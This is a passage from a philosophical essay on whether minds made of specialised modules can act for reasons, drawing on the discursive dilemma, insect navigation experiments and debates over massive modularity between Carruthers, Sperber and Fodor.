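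In the example, A leads B by only one point, so raising the shelter weight by about 17% would change the decision. An animal whose weights fluctuate slightly could keep moving between the two. Suppose it adds three points to the score of whichever place it is in. It will then leave A for B only if the shelter weight rises by more than two-thirds, and return only if the weight falls to at least a third below its original value. The extra points don't reflect food, shelter or hawks, but they help the animal finish what it starts.

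For a creature like the forager, it seems reasonable to count the weights as its own if they respond to its condition and stay steady enough for it to pursue its aims. A stricter suggestion is that the agent must be able to reflect on the weights and approve of them, as people can when they ask themselves whether they worry too much about getting wet. The forager cannot do this, but neither could a similar animal with an undivided mind.

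This defence is limited, because a system can add its modules' scores without combining their information. Suppose the food module detects a flock of finches at A, which is a sign of plenty of seeds. The predator module holds the information that hawks follow finches, but it cannot detect finches. An animal that could combine these facts would realise that A was about to become dangerous. The forager will still go to A, because neither module's score reflects the danger. Good arbitration can therefore answer the argument from conflict without answering the argument from generality.

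### Three judges and an inconsistent court

Groups of people face a similar problem. In Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant had a duty of care towards the injured person. The judges reach these views:

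| Judge | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities think that negligence caused the injury, that there was a duty of care, and that the defendant is not liable. If the court adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself. It finds the defendant not liable if it votes only on liability, but liable if it votes on the two conditions for liability and draws the conclusion that follows.

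Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. A group can let each of its judgments follow its members' views, or it can keep its judgments consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) relate the dilemma to their earlier theorem that no procedure for combining judgments can always give consistent results and also meet three minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must work whatever consistent views the members hold, treat all members alike, and apply the same rule to every question, using only the members' views on that question.

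The problem can also build up over time. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September a majority may want to spend more on everything else, even if each member has a consistent plan for balancing the budget. These policies cannot all serve the party's purpose, and voters would soon stop taking the party seriously.

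Pettit thinks that most groups with a common purpose therefore come under pressure to "collectivize reason", which means keeping the group's judgments consistent with one another. Groups usually do this by letting past judgments settle new ones, even when most members would now vote differently. Pettit holds that something counts as having beliefs and intentions only if it shows a certain rational unity. For example, it must tend to give up a belief when it meets evidence against it. A group that collectivizes reason shows this unity, so Pettit regards it as an agent in its own right.

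The group's view may then differ from that of every member. Suppose three worker-owners are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so if the group decides by voting on the conditions, it will accept the sacrifice. As in the case of the hedge, the whole reaches a decision that none of its parts prefers.

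### How modules differ from judges

The analogy is limited because the judges all answer the same questions, while the forager's modules mostly handle different ones. Only the predator module detects whether there is a hawk overhead, so there is no majority view about hawks. The court's dilemma would not have arisen if one judge had decided about the negligence, another had decided about the duty of care, and the court had drawn the conclusion that followed.

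A division of labour can thus protect modules from the discursive dilemma, but something then has to combine their answers. The court has the law, which states how the answers bear on liability, and judges who understand it, whereas the forager has at most some way of comparing scores. Voting cycles can still arise, because all three modules rank the same places, though for different reasons.

Judges also know that they belong to a court, so they can notice when its judgments conflict and discuss which one to give up. Pettit adds that a group's judgments get their definite content from the words its members use. The modules have no such words, so their states must get their content from elsewhere, such as their functions and their links to the environment. The risks of too much inconsistency also differ, since a group may lose its members' loyalty and a forager that dithers may starve.

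Having several parts is not enough to make a system an agent. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts an expert panel, which may be a candidate for some form of agency, with a random crowd of pedestrians, which lacks the necessary integration. Unlike the crowd, the panel has an organised way of forming joint judgments. The forager is less organised than the panel in some respects, as it has no procedure for detecting inconsistency, but its parts are much more closely connected than the pedestrians are. They share a body, and under a system of common weights each can affect what the body does.

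### Agents made of agents

The hawk might be both the forager's reason and something that the predator module responded to, although the discussion so far has treated these as alternatives. Pettit counts a group and its members as separate agents, even though the group cannot exist without them, because the group can form attitudes that the members do not share. Roelofs defends a similar view of single minds, in which the whole and some of its parts could both be agents.

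Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, whose brains exchange information through implants. Either can move the other's body and revise the other's thoughts, and they share all their values. They no longer think of themselves as "I", only as "we". On Rovane's account, they would have a single rational point of view and so would be one agent with two bodies. Roelofs agrees that the pair is an agent but thinks that Alfie and Bettie may each remain an agent too, because the connections within each brain might still be faster and more reliable than those between them. Each brain would then contain a *component point of view*, a more tightly connected cluster of thoughts within the pair's larger point of view.

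Such clusters would help explain conflict. If Alfie cares more about speed and Bettie more about certainty, Alfie may jump to a conclusion that Bettie rejects, and they may briefly try to move the same arm in different directions. The natural explanation is that two agents reached different conclusions, since saying only that the pair was undecided would leave out how the conflict arose.

We do not usually count part of an agent as another agent. Roelofs suggests that this may only reflect how we use the word, much as we do not call part of a rock a rock although it may be just like one. It would be a mistake to rule out a theory of the mind on such grounds. Rovane could reply that we need the concept of an agent to know whom we can talk to and reason with, and that nobody can address Alfie without involving Bettie. Roelofs grants that this is one purpose of the concept. But we also use it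 to explain behaviour, and for that it may be useful to recognise agents within agents.

Roelofs's argument shows at most that such a mind is possible. Whether any of the forager's modules is an agent would depend on how it works. There would be little reason to call the predator module an agent if it only made the animal dash away from dark shapes, and more reason if it could choose among escape routes and learn from its mistakes. Showing that a module was an agent would not show that the whole animal wasn't one.

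The last step of the argument from conflict therefore does not follow. Even if the hawk is the predator module's reason for steering towards the bush, it can also be the forager's reason for running there, as long as the forager's other aims had some bearing on whether it ran.

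## What do insects show about specialised systems in one animal?

Many biologists think desert ants and honeybees navigate using several separate systems. In *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit*, Wehner (2009) proposes that the ant has a number of domain-specific routines for navigation. Experimenters can isolate one routine by carrying an ant to a place where the others are no use. They can also put two routines in conflict and see which way the ant goes. Ants and bees therefore let us study what an animal does when its modules work alone and when they conflict.

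### How an ant gets home

In *path integration*, an ant keeps a running record of its distance and direction from the nest. It gets directions from a compass based on the sky and distances from a kind of odometer. After walking 30 metres north and then 40 metres east, the ant can head straight for the nest, 50 metres away, without retracing its steps. *How to Navigate in Different Environments and Situations* (2018) reports that, on featureless saltpans, the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* uses path integration to return to earlier feeding places as well as to the nest.

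If an experimenter catches one of these ants at a feeder and releases it elsewhere on bare ground, the ant walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. Then it searches around the spot where the nest would have been.

Ants also navigate by remembered landmarks, in two ways described in *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011). Near the nest, an ant compares the scene with a stored view and moves so that the match improves. Farther away, when it sees a familiar landmark, it walks in a particular compass direction, which may bring it to the next landmark. Ants can follow a familiar route this way even when their path integrator has the wrong position. Bumblebees also learn routes, gradually linking many patches of flowers into an efficient circuit (Collett, Chittka and Collett, 2013).

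Path integration accumulates errors, so an ant that relies on it usually ends up near the nest entrance but not at it. If it sees no familiar landmark, it begins a *systematic search*, walking in widening loops. This apparent third routine may not need a module of its own. In Cruse and Wehner's computer model, a random process changes the ant's direction, and the path integrator steers the ant back more strongly the farther it strays. Together these produce a search centred on the place where the nest should be. We therefore cannot count an animal's modules by counting its kinds of behaviour.

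### Honeybees released in the wrong place

*Invertebrate Minds* describes an experiment from 2000 in which Randolf Menzel and colleagues studied bees that had never foraged more than a few metres from their hive. The experimenters released the bees at random points much farther away. The bees had no foraging routes to follow, but they returned home quickly. Menzel's group suggested that the bees might have built up a map-like memory on exploratory flights before they started foraging, or might have learned the direction home from each of several landmarks.

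Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, used radar to record bees' entire flights. They caught bees that were leaving the hive or a feeder and released them somewhere unexpected. Some had visited the feeder themselves, while others had only followed a *waggle dance*, in which a returning forager indicates the direction and distance of food through her movements.

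The bees first flew straight, on the course they would have taken if nobody had moved them. Then they flew slowly, with many changes of direction. Finally they flew fast and straight, either to the hive or to the feeder first and then to the hive. They began these last flights from places all around the hive, too far away to be steering by sight of the hive or the feeder.

Menzel and colleagues conclude that the bees' memory is organised like a map, because the bees could set a course from any place in the familiar area and choose between at least two destinations. But they did not consult such a map straight away, because a bee that had just left the feeder at first flew as if it were still at the feeder, even though the landscape around it was different.

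### A map or a set of separate memories?

Cruse and Wehner think a *cognitive map* would let an animal combine its spatial memories and use them outside the context in which it learned them, whereas in a decentralised system each memory works only in the context where it was learned. They built a decentralised model to see how much insect behaviour it could reproduce. If it reproduced enough, they argued, we could give up the more complex hypothesis of a map.

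The model has a path integrator, a set of landmark memories and a network of motivations. The motivations compete in pairs: foraging against staying in the nest, going out against going home, and visiting food source A against visiting source B. A landmark memory can steer the simulated ant only if it fits both the direction of the trip and the current food source. An ant on its way home can therefore walk past a landmark from its outward route without reacting to it.

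Suppose that A is 100 metres north of the nest and B is 100 metres east of it. An ant has walked to each from the nest but never from one to the other. One day it finds no food at A and heads south-east, straight for B. The model can produce this shortcut without a map, even though it looks like map use. When the ant gives up on A, its motivation to visit B takes over, and the stored vector for B, 100 metres east of the nest, becomes the target. The path integrator tracks the ant's current position, 100 metres north of the nest, so the ant has to go 100 metres east and 100 metres south. It doesn't have to compare its memories of A and B.

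The model can also explain the displaced bees' behaviour. In the model, they fly about until they come across a familiar landmark, which activates a memory of the direction home. The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner suggest that the motivations to go out and to go home were both active in these bees and alternately controlled their flight, but say they do not know why the motivation to go out would have been active.

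They also propose an experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart. An experimenter catches an ant as it leaves the nest and carries it to A, where there is no food. Its path integrator is still at zero. If the model is right, the ant will walk 100 metres east and end up 100 metres north of B. An ant with a cognitive map could recognise A and walk south-east to B.

Supporters of the map have tried to rule out the decentralised explanation. In 2014 James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues shifted the internal clocks of displaced bees. Bees need their clocks to read directions from the sun, so if each landmark merely activated a remembered compass direction, the shift should have sent them the wrong way, but they still got home. Freie Universität Berlin's *Maps in Their Heads* presents the result as evidence that bees have a cognitive map similar to that of mammals and birds. But *Optimal multiguidance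 integration in insect navigation* (Hoinville and Wehner, 2018) reports that a newer decentralised model can simulate even the experiments designed to support a map.

Other results are compatible with both views. Menzel, Kirbach and Haas (2011), in *A Common Frame of Reference for Learned and Communicated Vectors*, say that their results fit either a common map or the combination of vectors over long distances. In 2023 Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reported that Menzel's team had found that bees can fly to a place indicated by a dance without starting from the hive. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, proposed that bees remember a network of places, each with its own view from the air.

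Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. They regard both abilities as requirements for a map made of vectors, but they say it is highly contentious whether insects have maps. Nobody has found cells in insects like those that support maps in vertebrates, according to *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023), although an insect map might depend on different cells. Evidence that insects take shortcuts would not settle the question either. *Navigating space and the developing mind* (2025) argues that, strictly speaking, shortcuts did not prove that even the rats that made the idea famous had a cognitive map.

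The evidence suggests that bees can do more with their spatial memories than the 2011 model allowed, but it doesn't suggest that they combine them all in one map. For the argument from generality, the dispute affects how widely a bee can use its information more than whether it has any reasons. With a map, a bee could use what it knows about a landmark on many journeys rather than only some, though even a complete map would give it generality only about space. A bee without a map would be like Hurley's monkey, which can make an inference about rank but not about trees.

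### When two guidance systems disagree

In the 2011 model, the path integrator has no influence while a landmark memory is active, but real ants do not seem to work like that. In 2012 Matthew Collett tested desert ants where path integration and route memory indicated different directions, and the ants took courses in between. Buehlmann, Mangan and Graham (2020), in *Multimodal interactions in insect navigation*, count Collett's work among the evidence that ants use the two systems at the same time.

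A compromise is often the best course if both systems are estimating the same direction and their errors are independent. There is a standard rule for how to weight them. The *variance* of a cue measures how widely its estimates scatter, so a reliable cue has a low variance. The rule weights each cue by the inverse of its variance. For two cues with variances V₁ and V₂, the weight of the first is

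w₁ = (1/V₁) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂),

and the weight of the second is 1 − w₁.

Suppose path integration gives a heading of 0 degrees, with a variance of 100, and vision gives 60 degrees, with a variance of 300. Path integration is three times as reliable, so it gets a weight of ¾ and vision gets ¼. The weighted average is ¾ × 0 + ¼ × 60 = 15 degrees. Its variance is 1/(1/100 + 1/300) = 75, which is lower than that of either cue. An ant that follows this rule will on average be closer to the right direction than one that uses only its better cue.

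This calculation goes wrong when the directions are far apart. If vision indicated 180 degrees, the ant would set off at 45 degrees, which neither cue supports. Models of insect navigation therefore usually add vectors. Each cue contributes an arrow in the direction it indicates, with a length that reflects its reliability, and the ant follows their sum. With arrows of lengths 3 and 1, the ant in the original example heads for about 14 degrees instead of 15. If the cues point in opposite directions, the ant follows the more reliable one.

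Wystrach, Mangan and Webb (2015), in *Optimal cue integration in ants*, tested whether ants weight their cues by reliability. They put path integration in conflict with visual memory in ants whose path integrators indicated different distances to the nest. Path integration gives a more reliable direction when the nest is farther away, because the same error in position changes the heading less. A one-metre sideways error in position puts the heading off by about 27 degrees when the nest is two metres away, but by only about 6 degrees at ten metres.

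The ants gave path integration more weight when the distance was longer, and by the amount the rule predicts. But a further experiment suggested that they do not estimate how certain their path integration is. They may just trust it more when the distance is longer, which usually gives the right result.

Other insects fit the rule less well. In *Weighted cue integration for straight-line orientation*, Shaverdian, Dirlik and colleagues (2022) gave dung beetles an artificial sun and a current of air to steer by, and varied how reliable each was. When the two conflicted, the more reliable cue dominated. A weighted sum of vectors explained the beetles' choices better than switching between cues, but the weights were not optimal and individual beetles had small biases.

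Experience and surroundings also affect the weights. *How to Navigate in Different Environments and Situations* reports that ants give a scene more weight as they see it repeatedly, until it can override path integration. When experimenters move the Australian ant *Melophorus bagoti* to an unfamiliar place, it walks only about half the distance home before it starts to search. In a channel that hides the landscape, it walks the whole distance. Its path integrator evidently works, but the unfamiliar scene seems to reduce the integrator's influence.

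Researchers have recently used simulations to explore how the weights could change from moment to moment. In Sun, Yue and Mangan's *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* (2020), the weight of vision depends on how familiar the view is, and the weight of path integration depends on the distance home. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* (2025) adds smell, which gets more weight where the odour is stronger. On one simulated walk of about 100 steps, smell dominated the first ten steps and the last ten. Simple rules like these could make an ant change its strategy during a walk, though real ants may do it differently.

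### Carruthers's argument that bees have beliefs and desires

Carruthers argued in 2004 that bees have simple minds with beliefs, desires and a little planning, and *Invertebrate Minds* restates the argument. He thinks that to have beliefs and desires, a bee must have some states that carry information and others that set goals. Both kinds of state must have parts that reflect what they are about, and they must select the bee's actions together because of how those parts fit. He does not think it is enough that we can interpret the bee as having beliefs and desires.

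These conditions exclude some flexible behaviour. A male cricket may sing to attract females, or wait silently near a singer and intercept the females that approach. If the singers disappear, a silent male may begin to sing. Carruthers thinks this could be an innate programme with two settings and a complicated trigger, which would not amount to acting on beliefs and desires.

Bees seem to do more. Suppose a bee has the information that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. It flies north if it is at the hive and wants nectar, and south if it is at the nectar and wants to go home. The same information leads to opposite actions because the bee's goal and position have changed. Bees are also less likely to dance for nectar that is dilute or far away, or when a storm is coming. Carruthers infers that they combine information about the place, the food and the conditions.

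Carruthers considers the alternative that bees have a separate module for each activity, running from perception to movement. Bees would need at least five of these modules, for scouting, returning to the hive, dancing, revisiting food and following dances. Each would repeat much the same calculations of distance and direction. He finds this "wildly implausible" and concludes that several systems supply information to a common decision-making process.

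Cruse and Wehner do not discuss Carruthers, but their model offers a third possibility. A single path integrator serves every trip, out or back and to either food source, so there is no need to repeat its calculations. Yet the landmark memories exchange no information with one another. The model also weakens the support that *Invertebrate Minds* draws from the radar experiments. Carruthers thinks that bees could fly to the feeder from a strange place only if they had a map-like memory and could calculate new routes from it. If Cruse and Wehner's explanation of those flights is right, bees could make them without either ability.

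Carruthers could reply that the model contains simple beliefs and desires. The stored vector carries information, the motivation sets a goal, and the ant's course depends on both. But he also requires that beliefs and desires fit together because of their parts. In the model, the motivation to visit B switches on the vector for B, and no part of that vector represents food. The bee's reluctance to dance for distant nectar does not show that its states have such parts either. A mechanism could reduce a sweetness signal according to distance and start a dance if the result was high enough. The bee would then combine two pieces of information without thinking that *nectar is far away*.

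Carruthers thinks Heyes and Dickinson ask too much when they require an animal to represent what its actions bring about. A bird that flies to its hidden seeds needs to know where they are, but it does not need to think that flying will get it there. This seems right about flying, since people walking to the shops rarely think about what walking does. But Heyes and Dickinson's tests can show that an animal is acting on a goal and not on a habit, and navigation experiments do not always show this. Aguilera Dreyse's objection concerns the bee's concepts, so it does not settle whether the bee is acting on a goal or a habit.

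### Is a compromise heading a reason the ant has?

An ant that walks at 15 degrees is following neither of the directions that its two guidance systems indicate. Both systems affect its course, even though neither can access the other's memories, so the argument from conflict does not apply.

But both systems estimate the way home, so the ant is not weighing one aim against another when it compromises between them. A ship's autopilot could similarly average two compasses, and few people would say that it had reasons for its course. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch, they also weight the two senses by reliability. They usually know nothing about these weights, which are not among their reasons, just as retinal disparity is not. The ant's weights likewise belong at the subagent level. If the ant has a reason for walking at 15 degrees, it is that home lies roughly in that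 direction.

To find out whether the ant has this reason, we need to know whether its response to the same kind of information changes with its aims. *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant* (Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden, 2013) provides some evidence that it does. Ants heading home follow the smell of a nest only when path integration indicates that they are close to their own. This makes sense because other colonies' nests smell similar and are dangerous to enter. Ants heading to a known feeder, however, follow the smell of food even when they are far from the feeder. Unexpected food is not dangerous and may save them a longer walk.

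Smell can override path integration when the ant is looking for food, but when it is going home, path integration determines whether smell has any influence. This is better evidence that the ant has a reason than a compromise heading is, because the ant's behaviour depends on its aim and its information together. The ant can also pursue the same goal in different ways, switching from path integration to landmarks or a search when it fails to reach the nest.

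Evolution may simply have given the ant one rule for going out and another for coming back. If these rules explained all its behaviour, the ant would be rather like Carruthers's cricket. But the ant also learns the particular places and routes to which the rules apply, and it can fail to get home even when nothing inside it has malfunctioned. When an experimenter moves it, its path integrator may register every step correctly and still lead it to a patch of bare sand.

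By Hurley's standard, then, an ant can plausibly have its own reason to walk in a certain direction, but only while it is travelling. This would be much less plausible if the ant averaged its cues in the same way whatever it was trying to do.

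## Can modules do the reasoning themselves?

Carruthers and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that modules can do the reasoning, sometimes singly but usually together. They reject the view that reasoning happens after the modules have finished, in a separate part of the mind that collects their results. On that view, an agent made entirely of modules would have nothing to reason with. If Carruthers and Sperber are right, such an agent may be able to combine its information, contrary to the argument from generality.

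### A very simple planner

Carruthers, in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, describes a simple module for working out what to do, which some animals might have. It follows these steps:

1. Take whichever desire is currently strongest, say a desire for P.
2. Search memory for a belief of the form "if Q, then P", or prompt other modules to produce one.
3. Check whether Q is something the animal knows how to do.
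4. If so, check whether the animal's surroundings allow it to do Q now. If they do, do Q.
5. If not, look for a belief of the form "if R, then Q" and repeat the checks with R.
6. After a fixed number of steps without success, move on to the next strongest desire.

Suppose a chimpanzee most wants to eat a nut. It believes it can eat the nut if the shell breaks, but it can't break the shell by hand. It also believes the shell will break if it hits the nut with a stone. It knows how to hit things and there is a stone within reach, so it hits the nut with it.

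The planner can be a module even though it has to handle beliefs about food, shelter, predators and anything else the animal cares about. Encapsulation limits what a system can consult while it works, not what it can take in. Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, gives the example of a word-recognition system, which takes speech sounds as inputs and has a mental dictionary as its database. Carruthers's planner can take a belief about anything as input, but it can do very little with it. It can link one conditional belief to another, but it can't even join two separate beliefs into "A and B". Most of what the animal believes makes no difference to the planner at any given moment.

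Even so, the planner could connect information from different modules. The forager's shelter module might supply the belief that digging loosens the soil, and its food module the belief that loose soil exposes roots. The planner could then link the two and make the forager dig for food. This works only if both modules represent loose soil in a form that the planner can recognise as the same. Aguilera Dreyse's honeybee does not meet this condition, because it has two unrelated symbols for the hive. But if the modules do share a form, the planner can combine information from two domains even though it is encapsulated.

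### Trying out a plan before acting on it

One weakness of the planner is that Q may be a terrible idea even if it would bring about P. For example, someone who is cold could get warm by setting fire to the furniture. The planner also works from only the strongest desire, which would leave the forager open to the argument from conflict.

Carruthers's remedy is *mental rehearsal*. Before doing Q, the animal imagines doing it, and the imagined scene goes to the same modules that normally process what it perceives. Some modules predict further consequences, and others respond with desire or aversion. The animal monitors its resulting bodily reactions, and a simple mechanism adds them up, strengthening or weakening its motivation to do Q.

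This could help the forager decide whether to go to the far bush, which has plenty of seeds but where a hawk often perches. When the forager imagines going there, the seeds produce a reaction of +8 and the hawk one of −10, for a total of −2. Imagining a nearer bush, which has fewer seeds but no hawk, produces +5, so the forager goes there instead. No module has represented both the seeds and the hawk, yet both have affected the choice before any hawk has appeared.

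Rehearsal would not connect everything. The forager's predator module holds the information that hawks follow finches, but it can't recognise finches, so it still won't respond to an imagined flock of them. Some other system would first have to label the finches in a way the predator module could use.

As evidence that apes rehearse, Carruthers describes a low-ranking chimpanzee that knows where some food is hidden and expects a dominant chimpanzee to follow her and take it. She walks the other way and starts to dig. When the dominant pushes her aside and takes over the hole, she doubles back and eats the food. Carruthers thinks she must have predicted what the dominant would do, even if she understood nothing about its beliefs. But she might have learned from an earlier accident that digging in the wrong place draws rivals away, so she need not have imagined anything. Stone tools provide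 better evidence about early humans. By about 400,000 years ago toolmakers were planning several strikes ahead, and they couldn't do this by routine because stones break unpredictably. This suggests that they rehearsed their strikes, but it isn't evidence that modules did the rehearsing.

The idea that we monitor our reactions comes partly from Antonio Damasio's work with patients who have damage to the front of the brain. These patients can often judge sensibly what they ought to do, but they fail to do it. Damasio thinks people normally turn such judgements into motivation by monitoring how they react to what they imagine, and that these patients have lost this ability.

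### Reasoning in words

Human reasoning is much more flexible than this. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers explains how the language faculty could combine the outputs of different modules. Suppose one module represents an object as in the corner with the long wall on its left, and another represents it as in the corner near the red wall. Because grammar lets us put one description inside another, the language faculty can produce a single sentence that contains both. If the person says the sentence silently, in *inner speech*, the language faculty also interprets it, as it would if someone else had spoken. The combined content can then go back to the other modules, which may draw new conclusions from it. Weiskopf would object that a faculty able to combine contents from every domain is not a genuine module.

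Language also lets us reason about what to want. The planner only finds means to goals, whereas people also ask whether one goal matters more than another. Carruthers suggests that we do this by turning desires into descriptions. Someone who wants P can also think that getting P would be *good*, and use that thought as a premise.

The difficulty is that ordinary reasoning makes us believe a conclusion because we believe the premises, but doesn't make us want anything. Suppose I want to be healthy. I conclude that health is good, that I need exercise to be healthy, and therefore that exercise would be good. These beliefs don't explain why I should now want to exercise.

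Carruthers offers two answers. We may have evolved an innate desire to do whatever we judge best. Or we may tend to go from thinking that something would be best to thinking that we *must* do it. That second thought would activate a module that evolved to deal with social obligations and normally produces a desire to comply. Either answer would help explain weakness of will. The judgement that I should exercise is only a belief, and the desire it normally produces may be weaker than my desire to stay on the sofa.

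On this account, a person's considered judgement affects action by producing one more desire, which other desires may outweigh. The judgement has no special power in the mechanism. If it still represents the person better than the desire for the sofa does, that must be because the person reached it by taking account of their health, their comfort and whatever else seemed to matter.

Some philosophers think that recognising a reason can move us to act without a desire. Carruthers replies that animals act on beliefs and desires, and that nobody has explained how evolution could have added a different system or replaced this one. He is right to ask for an explanation, but our ancestry can't settle the matter. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, criticises Carruthers's similar argument that human minds are massively modular because they developed by small steps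 from animal minds, which are massively modular. Wilson points out that a species can lose any trait over enough small steps, and that at least five million years of changes separate our minds from those of our animal ancestors.

### Inferences that depend on everything we believe

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor argued that modules could not do the kind of reasoning that people do. A module's computations are local, meaning that they use only the representation they are working on and perhaps a limited database. But the importance of a belief often depends on what else someone believes or plans. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow seriously complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, so you can't judge its importance from that belief alone.

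*Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor's book, separates two problems. The first concerns *global properties*, which depend on how a belief interacts with a larger set of thoughts. An example is how much a belief complicates a plan. The second concerns *relevance*. Almost any belief could matter to a problem, so the question is how the mind finds the ones that do without searching through all of them.

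Fodor's main evidence comes from science, where a discovery in one field can overturn a theory in another. He wrote that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". Carruthers answers that science is a poor model of individual thought. Scientists work together over many years and keep written records, while an individual has to reach most conclusions alone in seconds or minutes. Steven Pinker makes a similar reply in *So how does the mind work*. These replies weaken Fodor's evidence that each of us routinely takes everything we believe into account. But people do sometimes see that a seemingly unrelated fact is relevant, and a theory of reasoning has to explain how.

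In an example Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny gave in 1999, Max's confederate says he withdrew money from their London bank today, and Max suspects a lie because it is a public holiday in London. Currie and Sterelny conclude that no encapsulated module could be responsible for our judgements about other people's minds, since facts of any kind may bear on those judgements.

Carruthers replies that several modules could produce the judgement together. The module for understanding minds contains the information that a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and that people usually know whether they have just been to the bank. Whether the confederate is lying therefore depends on whether he went. Other systems supply the answer that he did not go, because the bank was closed. The first module can then conclude that he is lying without searching any information about public holidays.

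This shows how a module can use a fact that is not in its database, but it does not explain why Max's mind came up with the public holiday rather than any of the thousands of other things he knows about London.

### Modules that compete for resources

Sperber thinks that the mind could find relevant information without any part of it working out what is relevant. Suppose you see that the street is wet and are about to infer that it has rained. You also know that the city washes the street on the first of each month, and that today is the first. If you remember this, you will not conclude that it has rained. The date and the sight of the wet street may both make the memory more active, and so more likely to get the resources it needs to affect your reasoning. Each inference is still local, but which inferences take place depends on the context.

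*Modularity and relevance* develops this into a general account of flexibility. Sperber argues that human modules often fail to run to completion because they compete for a limited supply of energy, whereas Fodor thought that the right stimulus always activates a module. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people watching basketball players pass a ball failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The gorilla was in full view, but other processes were using the resources these viewers would have needed to recognise it.

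Sperber contrasts people with an idealised frog. The frog has one module for catching flies and another for escaping from predators, and escape always takes priority. This fixed order works because the two modules rarely have inputs at the same time. People have many more modules, many of which have inputs at any moment, so no fixed order would work well for them.

In Sperber's view, energy tends to flow to the processes with the greatest expected *relevance*. An input is more relevant the more it improves what someone knows and the less effort it takes to process. Hearing from your doctor that you have flu is more relevant than hearing that you have a disease spelled with the sixth, twelfth and twenty-first letters of the alphabet. You learn the same thing from both, but the second takes more effort.

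The brain can be guided by relevance without calculating it. The body mostly regulates the energy its muscles use without representing how hard they are working, and we feel the effort only roughly, once they begin to tire. Similarly, patterns of chemical or electrical activity might indicate how much a mental process is achieving and how much energy it is using. If two processes achieve the same amount but one uses increasing amounts of energy, resources could shift to the other.

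Sperber admits that this is vague and speculative. A process might also produce a lot of activity without producing any knowledge, as when someone spends the night worrying about a harmless remark. Sperber answers that the brain has to treat its own conclusions as improvements, and that evolution has probably eliminated procedures that did more harm than good. That would make the process reliable only on the whole. But people aren't perfectly sensitive to relevance either, and sometimes remember an important fact too late, so a theory of human reasoning should not have to explain better performance than people achieve.

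### Getting problems to the right module

Fodor's other objection concerns how inputs reach modules. If people have a module for detecting cheaters in social exchanges, something must first recognise that a situation is a social exchange. If a single system does this for situations of every kind, it will be less specialised than the modules it serves, so the mind will not be modular throughout. If another specialised module does it, something must select the inputs to *that* module, and the same problem arises again.

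The modularist can answer that no dispatcher is needed. Information could be available to many modules at once, and each could respond to whatever met its own input conditions. Sperber mentions Clark Barrett's proposal comparing modules to enzymes, which act on particular molecules in a shared mixture although nothing delivers the molecules to them.

This removes the regress, but not the whole problem. Colours and edges have physical effects on the eye that a simple detector could pick up, whereas social exchanges have no particular look or sound. To recognise one, a person may need to know what the people involved want and what they have agreed. Other modules could supply some of this information, but someone would have to show that they can. John Collins, in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, concludes that Fodor's argument does not make massive modularity incoherent, and that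 everybody faces the remaining empirical problem. A theory with a general-purpose reasoner must also explain how the reasoner recognises a social exchange, and calling the reasoner general does not explain this.

### A module for reasons

In the accounts discussed so far, modules produce reasoning by working together. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, summarise their case that reason is itself a specialised module. They define intuitions as conclusions that we are conscious of reaching without being conscious of how. You might see a dish on another table in a restaurant and feel sure that you would love it. The reason module produces intuitions about whether one thing is a good reason for another. For example, the closure of the banks may strike Max as a good reason to think that his confederate is lying.

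Mercier and Sperber think that this module evolved mainly for social purposes. We give reasons to justify ourselves and to persuade people, and we assess the reasons that others give us. They therefore expect people to be biased and rather lazy when producing reasons, since the first plausible argument for their own side will often do. They expect people to be more demanding when someone else is trying to persuade them. They also predict that people reasoning alone will tend to become more confident in their mistakes, while small groups whose members disagree but share some goals will often correct them. They say that studies of logical problems, forecasting and medical decisions support these predictions.

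The evidence better supports their view of what reasoning is *for* than the claim that reason is a module, because a general ability used mainly in arguments might show the same biases. Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, accepts most of their evolutionary case but is sceptical of the modular framework.

Their account could also seem to make our reasons less our own. If another module led me to order the dish, and the reason module then supplied the explanation that it looked spicy, the spice may have had nothing to do with my choice. My stated reason would then fail to explain the order, however well it justified it. But people also use reasons before they act, and an argument from a friend can change what they do. Justifying ourselves may also make us more unified, because a reputation belongs to the whole person. Someone who has publicly refused a dish because it contains meat has an incentive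 not to order the beef later.

Mercier and Sperber, in a 2011 paper, use "reasoning" only for cases where someone accepts a conclusion because they see the premises as reasons for it. They find no evidence of this in other animals or in children who cannot yet talk. If acting for a reason always required such reasoning, the forager would have no reasons because it can't think about reasons, not because it has modules.

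### Has "module" come to mean "part"?

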